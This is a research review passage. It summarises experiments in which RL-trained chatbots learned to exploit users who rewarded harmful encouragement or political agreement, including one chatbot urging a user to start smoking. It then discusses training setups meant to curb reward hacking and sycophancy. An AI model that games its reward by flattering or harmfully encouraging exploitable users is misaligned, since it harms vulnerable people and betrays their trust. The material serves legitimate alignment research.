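In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) found that a small change in the setting can reverse which models are most at risk. They trained 11 chat models, with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, in three simulated environments. In Therapy Talk, the model counsels people with ongoing problems such as substance abuse. In Action Advice, a general chatbot answers people who are considering something harmful for the first time. In the third, users ask about politics.

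A language model judged the chatbot's answers by predicting how satisfied each user would be. Half the users were easy to exploit because they rewarded harmful encouragement or agreement with their politics. In one Action Advice example, an aspiring fashion model asks whether to take up smoking to stay thin, and the trained chatbot urges her to start. A different language model rated how harmful the answers were. The researchers measured how much worse the chatbot treated the exploitable users than the others.

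The rank correlation between this gap and model size is 1 if larger models always have larger gaps and −1 if they always have smaller ones. It was −0.84 in Therapy Talk, +0.81 in Action Advice and +0.72 on politics. Larger models tended to be safer in Therapy Talk and more harmful in the other two environments.

Therapy Talk and Action Advice cover similar subjects, so the researchers changed Action Advice step by step to find out why their results differed. Telling the model that it was a therapist was enough to remove the correlation between model size and harm. Adding a description of the user as vulnerable shifted the correlation only slightly and unreliably. The correlation came close to the Therapy Talk result only after they also replaced the users' messages so that the writing style no longer revealed who was looking for approval. Larger models seem to respond better to explicit reasons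 for caution, but they are also better at noticing subtle signs that a user can be exploited.

In Therapy Talk, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chat models, while their safety-trained counterparts were much less harmful. Eshuijs and colleagues ran this comparison only in Therapy Talk, so they showed the reversal across environments only for model size. They did not test whether safety training also helps less, or even does harm, in the other two environments.

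The models' initial behaviour did not predict the outcome either. Three of the Qwen models began Therapy Talk with no gap between the two groups of users, but one of them ended up exploiting users more than the smallest models did. Only one of seven existing safety benchmarks, a test of sycophancy, predicted harm well, and it did so only in Action Advice.

### Which parts of a prompt to vary

System prompts are the easiest part to vary, and these experiments give good reason to vary them in testing. In training, new system prompts do not remove the incentive to hack if the scorer rewards the same trick under all of them, but they could still help a correction carry over to new contexts. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest training the correction under a plain prompt close to the model's default. Eshuijs and colleagues' results suggest adding different roles, since the role alone can change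 how a model treats the user. But Zhao and colleagues trained each model under a single prompt, so they did not test whether many prompts work better than one.

The main evidence on tools is that good behaviour in chat often doesn't carry over to tool calls. Adding unused tool definitions to existing prompts takes almost no effort, but the experiment that did this also changed the system prompts. Four training runs on the same user requests would separate the effects: one with neither change, one with only the tool definitions, one with only the new system prompts, and one with both.

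Including different kinds of exploit in training may matter more than widening the range of topics. Training on health conversations improved behaviour in code, whereas the auditor trained on sycophancy did little about code gaming. But these studies used different methods, and the health training rewarded broad traits such as honesty, which may transfer more easily than the ability to spot one trick.

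The evidence is weakest on what happens when the number of turns changes. Khalifa and colleagues used a single exchange, and Zhao and colleagues leave open whether their findings extend to a context that builds up over a conversation. *It's Just a Small Weapon* comes closest to a test. It trained models on multi-turn coding tasks and then tested them on single-turn tasks from School of Reward Hacks, but the type of task also changed, so the results can't isolate the effect of the number of turns.

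Most of these experiments also used a faulty program, examples of hacking or written grading criteria, so their results may not apply to a reward model trained on narrow prompts. Tool definitions and long system prompts may also be unfamiliar to such a reward model. A developer can check this before training by adding irrelevant tool definitions to comparisons that people have already labelled. These additions shouldn't change which answer is better, so if the reward model changes its choice, it is likely to misjudge the policy's answers to such prompts too.
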